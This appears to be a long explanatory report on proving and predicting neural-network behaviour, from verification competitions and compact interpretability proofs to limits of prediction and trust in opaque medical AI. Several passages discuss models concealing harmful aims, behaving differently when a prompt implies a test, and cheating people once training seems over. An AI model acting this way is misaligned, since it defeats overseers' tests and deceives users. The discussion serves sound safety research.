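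Anyone who relies on these proofs also has to trust the program that produced them. The fourth-placed program gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, which real chips don't provide. The organisers eventually want to require each program to output a proof that others can check.

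### What this means for language models

One set of tasks in the competition does concern chatbots. European law requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when someone asks, so the developer needs a way to recognise the question. The task's designers varied questions such as "Are you a robot?" by changing letters, words and whole sentences. They turned each variant into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing them all. The verifier had to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters recognises every point in the box as such a question.

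This is a real guarantee, but it covers only a box of numbers, and a new phrasing of the question might fall outside it. The classifier also only recognises the question, so the guarantee doesn't cover what the chatbot then replies.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether findings about attention heads in GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, still hold when the numbers representing each word in a sentence change slightly. Earlier researchers had found two heads in the first layer that detect a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences. They could prove that the first head's main target stayed the same under small changes in all 60 sentences, but they could prove this for the second head in only one. An engineer who checked only the original sentences could have missed how fragile the second head's behaviour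 was.

The method allowed only tiny changes, though. Even the larger ones were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region around a sentence contains no other sentence. The results across several layers are not strict proofs, because they rely partly on an error term estimated from samples, with a safety margin. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample.

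DeepSeek's V4-Pro is more than 11,000 times as large as the biggest network in the competition. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) states that existing verification methods do not readily apply to language models and aims for a weaker guarantee, a lower bound on the probability of harmful outputs for one fixed prompt. Such a bound can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

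### Ordinary software is easier to prove things about

Proofs about ordinary programs have advanced much faster, largely because language models now write them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and cover 239 entry points that developers use for testing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the program will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for specified inputs smaller than 64 megabytes on a modelled chip and operating system.

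People can accept a proof from Claude without trusting the model, whose behaviour nobody can guarantee. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense along the way. People still have to make sure that the statement proved is the one they wanted.

Programmers build software from parts with known purposes, so a proof can deal with one part at a time, but a network's weights do not come divided into such parts. The properties to be proved are also easier to state for software. For example, "this program never reads outside its own memory" is precise because memory consists of numbered locations, and a checker can compare each address with the permitted range.

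### Why "never deceives" is hard to state

A formal property of a model can refer only to things with an exact definition, such as its inputs, weights, activations and outputs. To prove that its assistant never deceives a nurse, the hospital would first have to define deception in these terms, which is difficult for several reasons.

Whether a statement is true often depends on facts outside the text. "500 mg is safe for this patient" might be true of one patient and false of another with the same record, because somebody forgot to record the second patient's allergy. If the assistant says this about the second patient, it is mistaken, but it hasn't deceived anyone. To tell deception from error, a definition would need to identify what the model takes to be true, perhaps as a pattern in its activations. Nobody has a tested account of this that covers a whole language model.

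A true statement can also mislead. If a nurse asks how much paracetamol a patient has had, the assistant might correctly answer "500 mg since noon" but leave out the 3,500 mg given that morning. Whether this misleads her depends on what she already knows and what she needs the answer for.

The hospital could train a second network to flag deceptive answers and try to prove that it would never flag an answer from the assistant. But such a proof wouldn't rule out deceptive answers that the second network misses.

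A narrower property may be more useful. "When the assistant reports a dose from the drug database, the number matches the database" is easy to state, and a few lines of ordinary code could enforce it. Engineers could verify that code with the methods Claude used. The hospital would then have a guarantee against one kind of false statement, although the assistant could still mislead people in other ways.

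### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Verification programs usually work from a network's structure and weights, without an explanation of the algorithm it uses. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether such an explanation would shorten proofs of the network's performance. They trained 151 small transformers with different random seeds, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

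Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models do this. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the sequence 10, 12, 11, 9, this would put about 71% of the attention on 12. When the gap between the largest number and the others is wider, the largest gets nearly all of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but this rarely causes errors, because few sequences contain only numbers that small.

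They then wanted to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy, a figure that the true accuracy cannot fall below. Each proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in the calculation.

The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (almost 17 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works.

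A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. In the sequence 20, 7, 50, 31, both 20 and 7 could distract the model from the right answer, but a mixture of the two can't distract it more than the worse one alone. The proof therefore only has to check simpler sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one distractor. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose these. If the model gets all the relevant simpler sequences right, it must get the original right too. The proof also assumes the least favourable order, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because the order hardly matters.

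Even shorter proofs avoid going through every set of three. Since numbers well below the largest get little attention, a proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst case for which one is present. It can also replace the table of attention scores with a simple pattern that depends only on the size of the number, and allow for the difference between the pattern and the actual scores.

A proof has to assume that whatever it leaves unexplained is as harmful as possible, and most of the accuracy is lost this way. Suppose two parts of a network contribute to the margin by which the right answer wins. When the largest number is odd, the first part contributes 10 and the second 0, and when it is even, the first contributes 0 and the second 10. The margin is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0, because it combines an even number for the first part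 with an odd number for the second. If we know that the second part depends almost entirely on the largest number, we can add its average for each largest number to the first part before taking the worst case, which recovers the 10. In one set of proofs, adding a trick of this kind raised the bound from 35% to 70%.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every model. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models and with the last two counts rounded to powers of two by the researchers:

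| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Check sets of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Group the small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |
| Also use a cheaper bound on the error | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

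The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Further reductions in operations are small and lose much more accuracy.

### A measure of how much is understood

The last column of the table shows what Gross and colleagues call unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of free values someone would still have to fill in to describe the model's behaviour completely, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. Running every sequence uses no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or about 1.1 billion values (64⁵). Knowing that the model consists of a few separate parts that combine in a known way reduces this to about 16,000.

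This makes it possible to measure partial understanding of a model. Someone with the 95.3% proof understands measurably more of the model's structure than someone who has only run it. It is also hard to get a high bound from an explanation that is wrong or leaves out the mechanism. The explanation "it always gives a safe dose" would not help anyone derive a bound from the weights, however many answers it matches. If an explanation of the mechanism is wrong, the proof has to allow for the difference between the explanation and the real network, which lowers the bound. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this. Among proofs that replaced the attention scores with the simple pattern, the bounds tended to be higher for models that fitted the pattern more closely.

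The number of unexplained dimensions means little without the bound. The last two proofs in the table leave the same number unexplained, but one proves a bound of 67.5% and the other 31.6%. These two measures of understanding can therefore rank explanations differently. The bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The trick with averages raised it from 35% to 70%, while the rounded counts of operations and unexplained dimensions stayed the same. A low bound may therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or only that nobody has found a better proof.

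### Where short proofs stop working

Small errors are the main obstacle to proving such guarantees. The attention scores in these models come from multiplying several matrices (grids of numbers), each close to a simple pattern with some noise. Gross and colleagues tried to save work by simplifying each matrix separately. The resulting errors partly cancel when the matrices are multiplied, but the researchers couldn't assume this in a proof without justifying it. They had to allow for a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the bound trivial.

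The error a proof has to allow for can be much larger than the typical error. If 10,000 small errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total will typically be around 100, but a proof that doesn't account for their signs has to allow for 10,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If they are right, better interpretability research would not always lead to shorter proofs.

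Gross and colleagues also tested only very simple networks, with one layer and none of the feed-forward blocks that hold most of a typical language model's weights. They checked their approach on 604 further models with other sequence lengths, but all of them did the same task. Finding the largest of four numbers also has an exactly defined right answer and a known distribution of inputs, and nurses' questions have neither. They suggest that future work might estimate the typical effect of the noise instead of assuming the worst case.

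### Estimating from the weights

Mechanistic estimation follows that suggestion by calculating a network's average output from its weights instead of running the network on samples. It treats whatever the calculation leaves unexplained as ordinary noise. For example, a single unit might pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output can be calculated exactly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

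Such a calculation is hard to carry through many units and layers. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published a method that passes a statistical summary from layer to layer. It works well in wide networks because each unit adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, and such sums roughly follow a bell curve. Tracking more kinds of departure from the curve takes more computing but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

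Wu and colleagues proved how fast this is compared with sampling for wide random networks of a fixed depth. For a network with n units in each layer and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², as long as ε is small enough. The advantage over sampling should therefore grow in proportion to the width. The proof covers units that apply a polynomial, but the experiments used the more common kind described above.

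In the experiments, the method's advantage over sampling depended heavily on depth. It rose to a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers instead of four. With eight, the method's most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues gave the method about as much computing as 5,700 samples would take. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. With 5,700 samples, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing such an event even once, so sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero. (In practice the method is slower than these comparisons suggest, because the researchers counted operations, and their current program spends most of its time on steps that contribute few of them.)

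Several problems are still unsolved, even for random networks:

- **Deep networks.** Errors build up from layer to layer, and nobody knows whether any method of this kind can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.
- **Narrow networks.** With few units per layer, the sums are further from a bell curve, and tracking more departures can make the estimate worse. It is unknown whether such a method can match sampling when the width stays fixed and the permitted error shrinks towards zero.
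- **Trained networks.** Training makes weights depend on one another in ways that the calculation doesn't expect. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, and think that this may require a record of how training went.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a very small network to imitate another one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the calculation became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

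### An estimate is not a proof

The theorem by Wu and colleagues covers the method's average error over many networks with random weights, so it doesn't limit the error for any particular network. A compact proof gives a bound on a particular model's accuracy that holds however the model's unexplained parts combine. In the example with 10,000 errors of unknown sign, a proof has to allow for a total of 10,000, whereas a mechanistic estimate would put the total near zero, with a likely error of about 100. The estimate will usually be far closer to the truth, but it can be badly wrong if the signs are related.

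Suppose an engineer calculated from the assistant's weights that it would give an unsafe dose once in ten million answers. This would be a forecast, like those developers make by replaying old conversations, but it could cover failures too rare to appear in any replay. She would still have to assume that the parts of the network she had not explained behave like noise. If training had left a rule that made several safeguards fail together, as with the alarm whose three conditions share a common cause, the true rate could be thousands of times higher even if her arithmetic were correct.

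## Are there limits to prediction that no method can remove?

Better methods might one day let an engineer calculate how often the hospital's assistant will give an unsafe dose. Some philosophers and researchers argue that no method could remove some limits on prediction. Most of their arguments establish a limit, but a narrower one than their conclusions suggest.

### Unlimited hypotheses fit any set of tests

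The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, argues that nobody can reliably show that a language model is aligned, meaning that its behaviour fits human values. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can only ever observe a model in a finite number of situations.
2. Any finite set of observations fits unlimited rules that the model might have learned, including harmful ones that differ from the good rule only in situations nobody has observed.
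3. Therefore, no set of observations can show that the model has learned the good rule.

Arvan compares "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both rules. That date has passed, but a future date would work the same way. Arvan also applies the argument to interpretability, because a study of a network's internals covers only some situations too.

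The same is true of every empirical science. All the trials of paracetamol fit the hypothesis that it is safe at the usual dose, and also the hypothesis that it is safe until 2030 and poisonous afterwards. Doctors can't be certain that the second hypothesis is false, but they have good reason to think it very unlikely, because nothing in the drug's chemistry depends on the date.

Infinitely many bad hypotheses can also have a small total probability. Suppose the hospital gives a 0.5% chance to the assistant starting to lie tomorrow, 0.25% to the day after, 0.125% to the day after that, and so on. The chances for all future dates add up to only 1%. The hospital would still have to justify these numbers, but the argument doesn't rule that out.

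Arvan goes further and concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because misaligned rules vastly outnumber aligned ones. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show the flaw in this kind of reasoning with the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 different functions fit those examples perfectly, and almost all of them give wrong answers to nearly every other sum. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new sums, but such networks can solve them.

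Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for failing on new data, and got networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on others. Ordinary training avoids such networks, so we can infer little from their number about how likely we are to get one.

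*counting arguments in ai safety* takes a milder view, using a puzzle about an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The chance that a random line across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick the line's two end points at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. Counting therefore gives a probability only after we have said how the selection works. The post accepts that counting may still be weak evidence. One commenter objects that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of choosing goals that wasn't designed to favour them. But training is designed to favour some behaviours, so the dispute is about how well training works.

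Arvan's own remedy also depends on induction. He thinks the only way to make AI systems behave acceptably is the way we do it with people, through policing and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. Anyone who relies on deterrence is predicting how a system will respond to incentives, based on how it, or something like it, has responded before.

### What remains if a model may conceal its aims

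Unlike a drug in a trial, a model may be able to notice that it is being tested. Arvan points out that a model with harmful aims would have a reason to hide them until it could act on them. This makes concealment less arbitrary than a rule that switches on a particular date, and it makes good test results less informative.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that good behaviour in a finite set of tests is consistent with a group of possible models, some of which behave differently outside those tests. The proof assumes that the model receives some signal correlated with being tested and is flexible enough to act on it. In Santos-Grueiro's illustration, ordinary training on examples was enough to make a small Llama model comply with its rules when a prompt openly said that it was a test, and behave differently when the prompt only implied this.

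The theorem covers accidental reactions to test-like wording as well as deliberate concealment. Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests are still useful because they can reveal failures and show how a model behaves under stated conditions.

A model can conceal a harmful rule only if it can tell tests from real use. In Arvan's example, the model has to learn the date and whether it has power from its inputs. Testers could tell it that the date is 2 January 2026 and give it simulated control of a power grid. If it believed them, a model with Arvan's harmful rule would start lying and fail the test. If it recognised the simulation, the testers would need other evidence, such as its internal activations.

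Belrose and Pope see little reason to expect models to scheme in this way. In later studies, models behaved differently when a prompt looked like a test. This makes concealment harder to dismiss, although it doesn't show that those models had hidden aims.

### When running the system is the quickest way to predict it

Even a model with nothing to hide might be too complicated to predict. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, bases an argument on computational irreducibility, the property of systems whose future state nobody can find faster than by running them:

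1. Ecosystems are often irreducible, because their relevant features are hard to list in advance, their parts interact in complex ways, and they can enter entirely new states.
2. An advanced AI agent and its surroundings will probably share these features.
3. Therefore, the quickest way to predict what the agent will do is to run it in that exact environment, and studying its internals will probably offer no shortcut.

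The second step is an analogy, which Park presents as plausible rather than certain. He compares detailed interpretability research to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons up, which he considers a failure. Researchers can read every weight in a network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, but Park expects this to speed up progress only moderately.

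In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), Wolfram also connects irreducibility with neural networks. He thinks training typically finds a "quite wild computation" that happens to give the right results, not a mechanism anyone could explain. This can't be true of every part of every network, since researchers have traced how small models close quotation marks and pick the largest of four numbers.

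Park accepts that coarse predictions may be possible where detailed ones are not. He quotes ecologists who say we may be unable to predict which tree species will fill a gap in a forest, but can still roughly predict the forest's overall mix of species.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this idea on the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a rule that would correctly predict some feature of the blocks without tracking every cell. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

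One of these automata, rule 146, produces patterns that look random, but a run of three or more black cells can arise only from a run two cells longer one step earlier. So to find out whether three particular cells will all be black after 1,000 steps, we only have to check whether the 2,003 cells centred on them are all black at the start. Running the automaton to get the same answer would take about a million cell updates.

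Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, but the fully predictable feature that Israeli and Goldenfeld found in it is trivial: a certain pattern of five cells never appears after the first step. They couldn't simplify 16 of the automata, and they don't know whether more computing power would have let them. So irreducible systems can have predictable features, but we can't assume that the feature we care about is one of them.

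*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) proves that for any agent that meets its definition of autonomy, there is at least one property for which no program can always work out whether the agent and its surroundings will ever have it. The theorem does not establish how many other properties are predictable. It also concerns an unlimited future, whereas we can find out what happens in the next 1,000 steps by running the agent and its surroundings for 1,000 steps.

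In a comment on Park's post, the AI researcher Erik Jenner agreed that nobody could predict an advanced AI's actions in detail without running it. But he pointed out that people who can't predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program, can still predict that it will beat them. If we examined an unfamiliar chess network and found that it searched possible moves and gave high scores to winning positions, we could guess without seeing a game that it played well.

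Jenner then imagined a researcher finding a computation that seems to check whether an AI is still in training. When she changes the result, the AI starts trying to cheat simulated people out of money. He called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but said that Park's argument does not rule it out. He also objected to running the system instead of interpreting it, because a deceptive AI might behave well until it had a real chance to do harm.

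AlphaZero's victory is easy to predict because the program works towards it. If one route to a win is blocked, the program searches for another, so the details of play hardly matter. An unsafe dose that the assistant gives once in a million answers may be harder to predict, because the assistant need not be working towards it and it may depend on an unusual combination of words. The answer to a coarse question such as "Will this assistant ever give an unsafe dose?" may therefore depend on exactly the details that Park thinks we cannot predict.

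### What a short explanation leaves out

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) also uses rare cases to argue that explanations short enough for a person to keep in mind are of little use for safety. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while such an explanation would be about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

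They also point to a disappointing result from 2023. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts did it less well, so other parts must also have been involved.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* answers a similar objection from a different critic. The post agrees that understanding an AI down to every neuron is neither likely nor desirable. It argues that this may be unnecessary, because we can describe the behaviour of many systems at one scale without knowing the details at a smaller one. For example, an engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand from its beams and loads, without knowing how the atoms in the steel are arranged.

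If language models are similar, deception might be a large-scale behaviour, and only a handful of such behaviours might be active as the model produces each token. A program could then check every token for deception using little compute and without a complete explanation of the model. The post presents this only as a plausible story, with less than a 50% chance of being right, but that is enough for its aim of showing that interpretability is not hopeless in principle.

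The separation of scales can fail in a bridge, where a microscopic crack can grow until a beam breaks. It may fail more easily in language models. For example, a description that ignores wording would miss the large changes in risk that Angell and colleagues produced just by rewording a question.

But a short explanation can still cover the dangerous cases. If nearly all the assistant's unsafe doses occurred when a patient's weight was missing from the record, the hospital could learn most of what it needs to know about these rare failures from one sentence, even if that sentence left out almost everything else the model does. If the failures have thousands of unrelated causes, no short explanation will cover them, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are right. A long explanation might still help if a computer could use it.

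Their objection also applies to the approach they recommend instead, which starts from broad patterns of activity across many units. Researchers can strengthen or suppress these patterns, for example to make a model more honest. But the patterns are also summaries, and could miss an unusual case just as easily.

### Why some explanations are hard to compute

Suppose the hospital has a small network that uses four yes/no facts about a patient to decide whether to flag a dose. It has learned to flag the dose if the patient has liver disease, or if the patient both weighs under 50 kg and has already had paracetamol today. The fourth fact, whether the patient is left-handed, doesn't affect the decision.

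A sufficient reason for an output is a set of facts about a patient that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. If all four facts are true of a patient, liver disease alone is a sufficient reason for the flag, and so is the combination of low weight and the earlier dose.

The rule makes this obvious, but an engineer may have only the weights. She can show that a set of facts is not sufficient by finding one counterexample, which she can check by changing the other facts and running the network once. Proving that the set is sufficient requires ruling out every counterexample, and with 300 yes-or-no facts, ten of them fixed, there are 2^290 ways to fill in the rest, or about 10^87.

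Problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof of this kind belong to a class called coNP. (In the related class NP, every "yes" answer has one.) Checking a sufficient reason in a neural network is coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in coNP. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No fast method for checking sufficient reasons exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

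The difficulty arises because networks can do logic. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, a unit that adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0 outputs 1 only when both inputs are yes. Another unit can swap yes and no by subtracting its input from 1. A network of such units can represent any logical formula. Working out whether some combination of facts would change its output can therefore mean working out whether a complicated formula can ever be true, which is a famously hard problem.

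*Local vs. Global Interpretability*, by Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz, extends the work of Barceló and colleagues from explanations of one output to explanations that hold for every input. These are the results for sufficient reasons:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts settle the output for this patient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
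| What is the smallest set that settles it for this patient? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does knowing these facts settle the output for every patient? | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that settles it for every patient? | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Checking a given sufficient reason for one patient means asking whether every way of filling in the other facts gives the same output. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder, because it means searching for a small set of facts that passes this check. In the table, "Σ₂ᵖ-complete" refers to this nesting of one hard question inside another, and complexity theorists generally believe that such problems are strictly harder than those in coNP.

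For networks and trees, the smallest set for every patient is easier to find. The engineer can start with all the facts and try removing them one at a time, keeping only those she can't do without. Bassan and colleagues prove that this leads to the same set whatever order she uses. In the example, that set is liver disease, weight and the earlier dose. With 300 facts, she needs only 300 checks, although each check may be slow in a neural network.

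For a single patient, the reason she finds depends on the order in which she tries removing facts. If she tries removing liver disease first, she ends up with low weight and the earlier dose, and never finds the smaller reason. A patient described by 300 facts can have up to about 10^89 reasons from which no fact can be removed.

A linear model's prediction for one patient is easy to explain. To explain its predictions for every patient at once, we have to know whether any combination of the known facts puts the score so close to the cut-off that the remaining facts could change the result. That can be as hard as deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is a standard hard problem.

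### What the hardness results do not show

The results show that, if P ≠ NP, no method can quickly compute guaranteed explanations for every possible network. They don't rule out computing them for large networks in practice, because they concern the hardest cases, which training might rarely produce. The theorem about decision trees was similar, since it required a limit that held for every distribution. Checking networks is also hard in the worst case, yet verification programs already settle most of the problems in their annual competition.

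*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that a model about the size of GPT-3 could, in principle, hide its deception so well that no friendly AI that fits in the universe could find it. The post considers training very unlikely to produce such a model, because networks that learn from data have more structure than arbitrary programs. This is reasonable for models that might become hard to inspect by accident, but less reassuring if somebody deliberately builds one that way.

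The results also don't show that the hardest cases take exponential time, meaning time that multiplies by at least some fixed factor with each added variable. Researchers used to support such claims with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving the logic problem SAT takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method for the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. The method's running time grows more slowly than any exponential, and it can also count the solutions.

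Checking a network might still take exponential time, but we can no longer infer this from the hypothesis. The refutation is also compatible with P ≠ NP, because a method can take less than exponential time and still more than polynomial time. For example, 2^√n grows more slowly than 2^n but eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

The new methods don't yet make anything easier in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a problem must be before OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every possibility. Even for the faster of its two versions, the problem must have at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

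### What each argument excludes

Arvan's argument rules out certainty about situations that nobody has observed. If Park is right about irreducibility, the hospital can't predict the assistant's actions in fine detail without running it, but might still predict how often the assistant will give an unsafe dose. Hendrycks and Hiscott give good reasons to doubt that an explanation of a large model can be both short and complete. If P ≠ NP, the complexity results rule out a method that quickly finds guaranteed explanations for every network.

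The hospital doesn't need any of these to support a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to questions about adults recommend an unsafe dose". Concealment is the more serious problem, because an assistant that recognises tests could pass them all and still exceed that rate on the wards.

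## Can trust in an opaque system be justified?

The hospital must decide whether nurses may rely on its assistant, although it has neither a full explanation of the assistant nor a proof that it is safe. According to computational reliabilism, a philosophical view, belief in a system's output is justified if a reliable process produced that output, whether or not anyone understands the process. This seems right but incomplete, because a system can be reliable in one setting and not in another, and it often takes some understanding of how the system works to tell which differences matter.

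### Trusting and being entitled to trust

Suppose a nurse trusts the assistant because it sounds confident. The assistant happens to be accurate, but she would have trusted an inaccurate one that wrote in the same style. A colleague trusts it because pharmacists checked 3,000 of its answers and found no unsafe dose. The colleague's trust is better justified, because an inaccurate assistant would probably have failed that check.

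Trusting one answer is different from trusting the system that gave it. A pharmacist who has worked out a dose herself can accept the assistant's answer without trusting the assistant in general. A nurse with good reason to trust the assistant in general should still reject an answer of "5,000 mg", because she knows this exceeds the maximum daily dose for an adult.

### What makes a system reliable

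The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, people can be justified in believing what they see without knowing how the eye works. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applied this idea to computer simulations, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extended it to medicine, using the example of an imagined system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even if none of them could follow the calculation.

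In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) counts a system as reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. He means a tendency to be right "across an appropriate range of cases", including cases that have not come up yet. A record of 10,000 correct doses is evidence of this tendency only for similar cases.

Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so people must rely on what Durán calls reliability indicators. Durán and Jongsma list four: checks against known solutions and real data, tests of whether a result depends on a model's particular assumptions, a history of what has worked and failed, and expert knowledge. The 2026 chapter groups a longer list under technical performance, links to established science, and scrutiny by other people.

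Outside scrutiny can reveal problems that the first two miss. In the preprint of *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) describes how researchers used an AI system called BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for people with poor immunity. The original researchers largely agreed, and work on the drug continued with that limit in mind.

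Durán does not consider a system reliable just because it is highly accurate in a test. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, and the network reached an AUROC of 0.954. Durán calls the network unreliable because its two categories have no connection to what lawyers, psychologists and sociologists know about crime.

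That verdict is surely correct, but it fits awkwardly with a definition based on true outputs, since most of the network's outputs in the test were true. The two are easier to reconcile if we treat the indicators as evidence about whether the accuracy will last. We have no good reason to think that faces reveal whether someone is a criminal, so the network had probably picked up some other difference between the two sets of photographs, which might be absent from the next set.

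### The regress objection to transparency

Durán and Jongsma object to the common view that the way to justify trust in an opaque system is to make it less opaque. They argue that this only moves the problem to whatever is used to explain the system. Suppose a second program produces a heat map of the parts of a scan that led a model to diagnose cancer. The map gives a doctor a reason to believe something about the model only if the second program describes the model correctly. But the second program is usually opaque too, so she would need a third program to explain the second, and so on.

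*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a 2018 experiment that compared heat maps of a trained network with heat maps of the same network with random weights. The maps often looked alike, so they can't have shown what the trained network had learned.

However, the same experiment suggests how to stop the regress. The researchers didn't need a third program to explain the heat maps, because they could test the maps. If another kind of map passed such tests, a reliabilist would have the same sort of reason to believe it as to believe any other reliable system. The regress also doesn't affect a tree with eight leaves, which people can read without a second program, or a compact proof, where anyone can check the explanation against the weights.

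Durán also objects that justifying an output by citing the functions that computed it is circular. Even if Wu and Zhang had known exactly how their network measured mouths and eyes, they would have been no closer to showing that these measurements indicate criminality. We can know why a model gave an answer without knowing whether the answer is true. But an explanation can still give us a reason to doubt the answer, for instance if it shows that a diagnosis depends on a label printed in the corner of a scan.

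Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as one more indicator of reliability, although they think it can never be enough. In his lecture slides *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, Durán says that we should abandon transparency as a way of justifying outputs. Durán and Jongsma's earlier position is easier to defend, because a reliabilist has no reason to ignore a well-tested explanation.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

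Doctors have given paracetamol for decades, though researchers still disagree about exactly how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often works like this, and that we should judge AI models as we judge drugs, preferably by randomised trials. Such trials assign patients to groups by chance, so any large difference in outcomes between the groups is probably due to the treatment. Grote credits London with insisting that what matters is whether patients do better, which a model's accuracy doesn't guarantee.

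Grote's main objection is that the results of drug trials carry over to new places better than those of model trials. If a drug trial included all the relevant groups of patients, doctors elsewhere can often expect a similar effect, though philosophers of science dispute how far this holds. A model's performance can drop even in another hospital in the same city. Grote gives the example of a model that, during development, detected an eye disease better than specialists did. When it was used in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable.

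The reason is probably that a drug acts on bodies, which work in much the same way in Bangkok and Boston, while a model acts on data, which each hospital produces differently. Doctors also know more about drugs than London's comparison suggests. They may not know exactly how paracetamol relieves pain, but they know that the liver breaks it down and that an overdose can destroy the liver. With this partial understanding, they know to be careful with patients who have liver disease, even if a trial included none.

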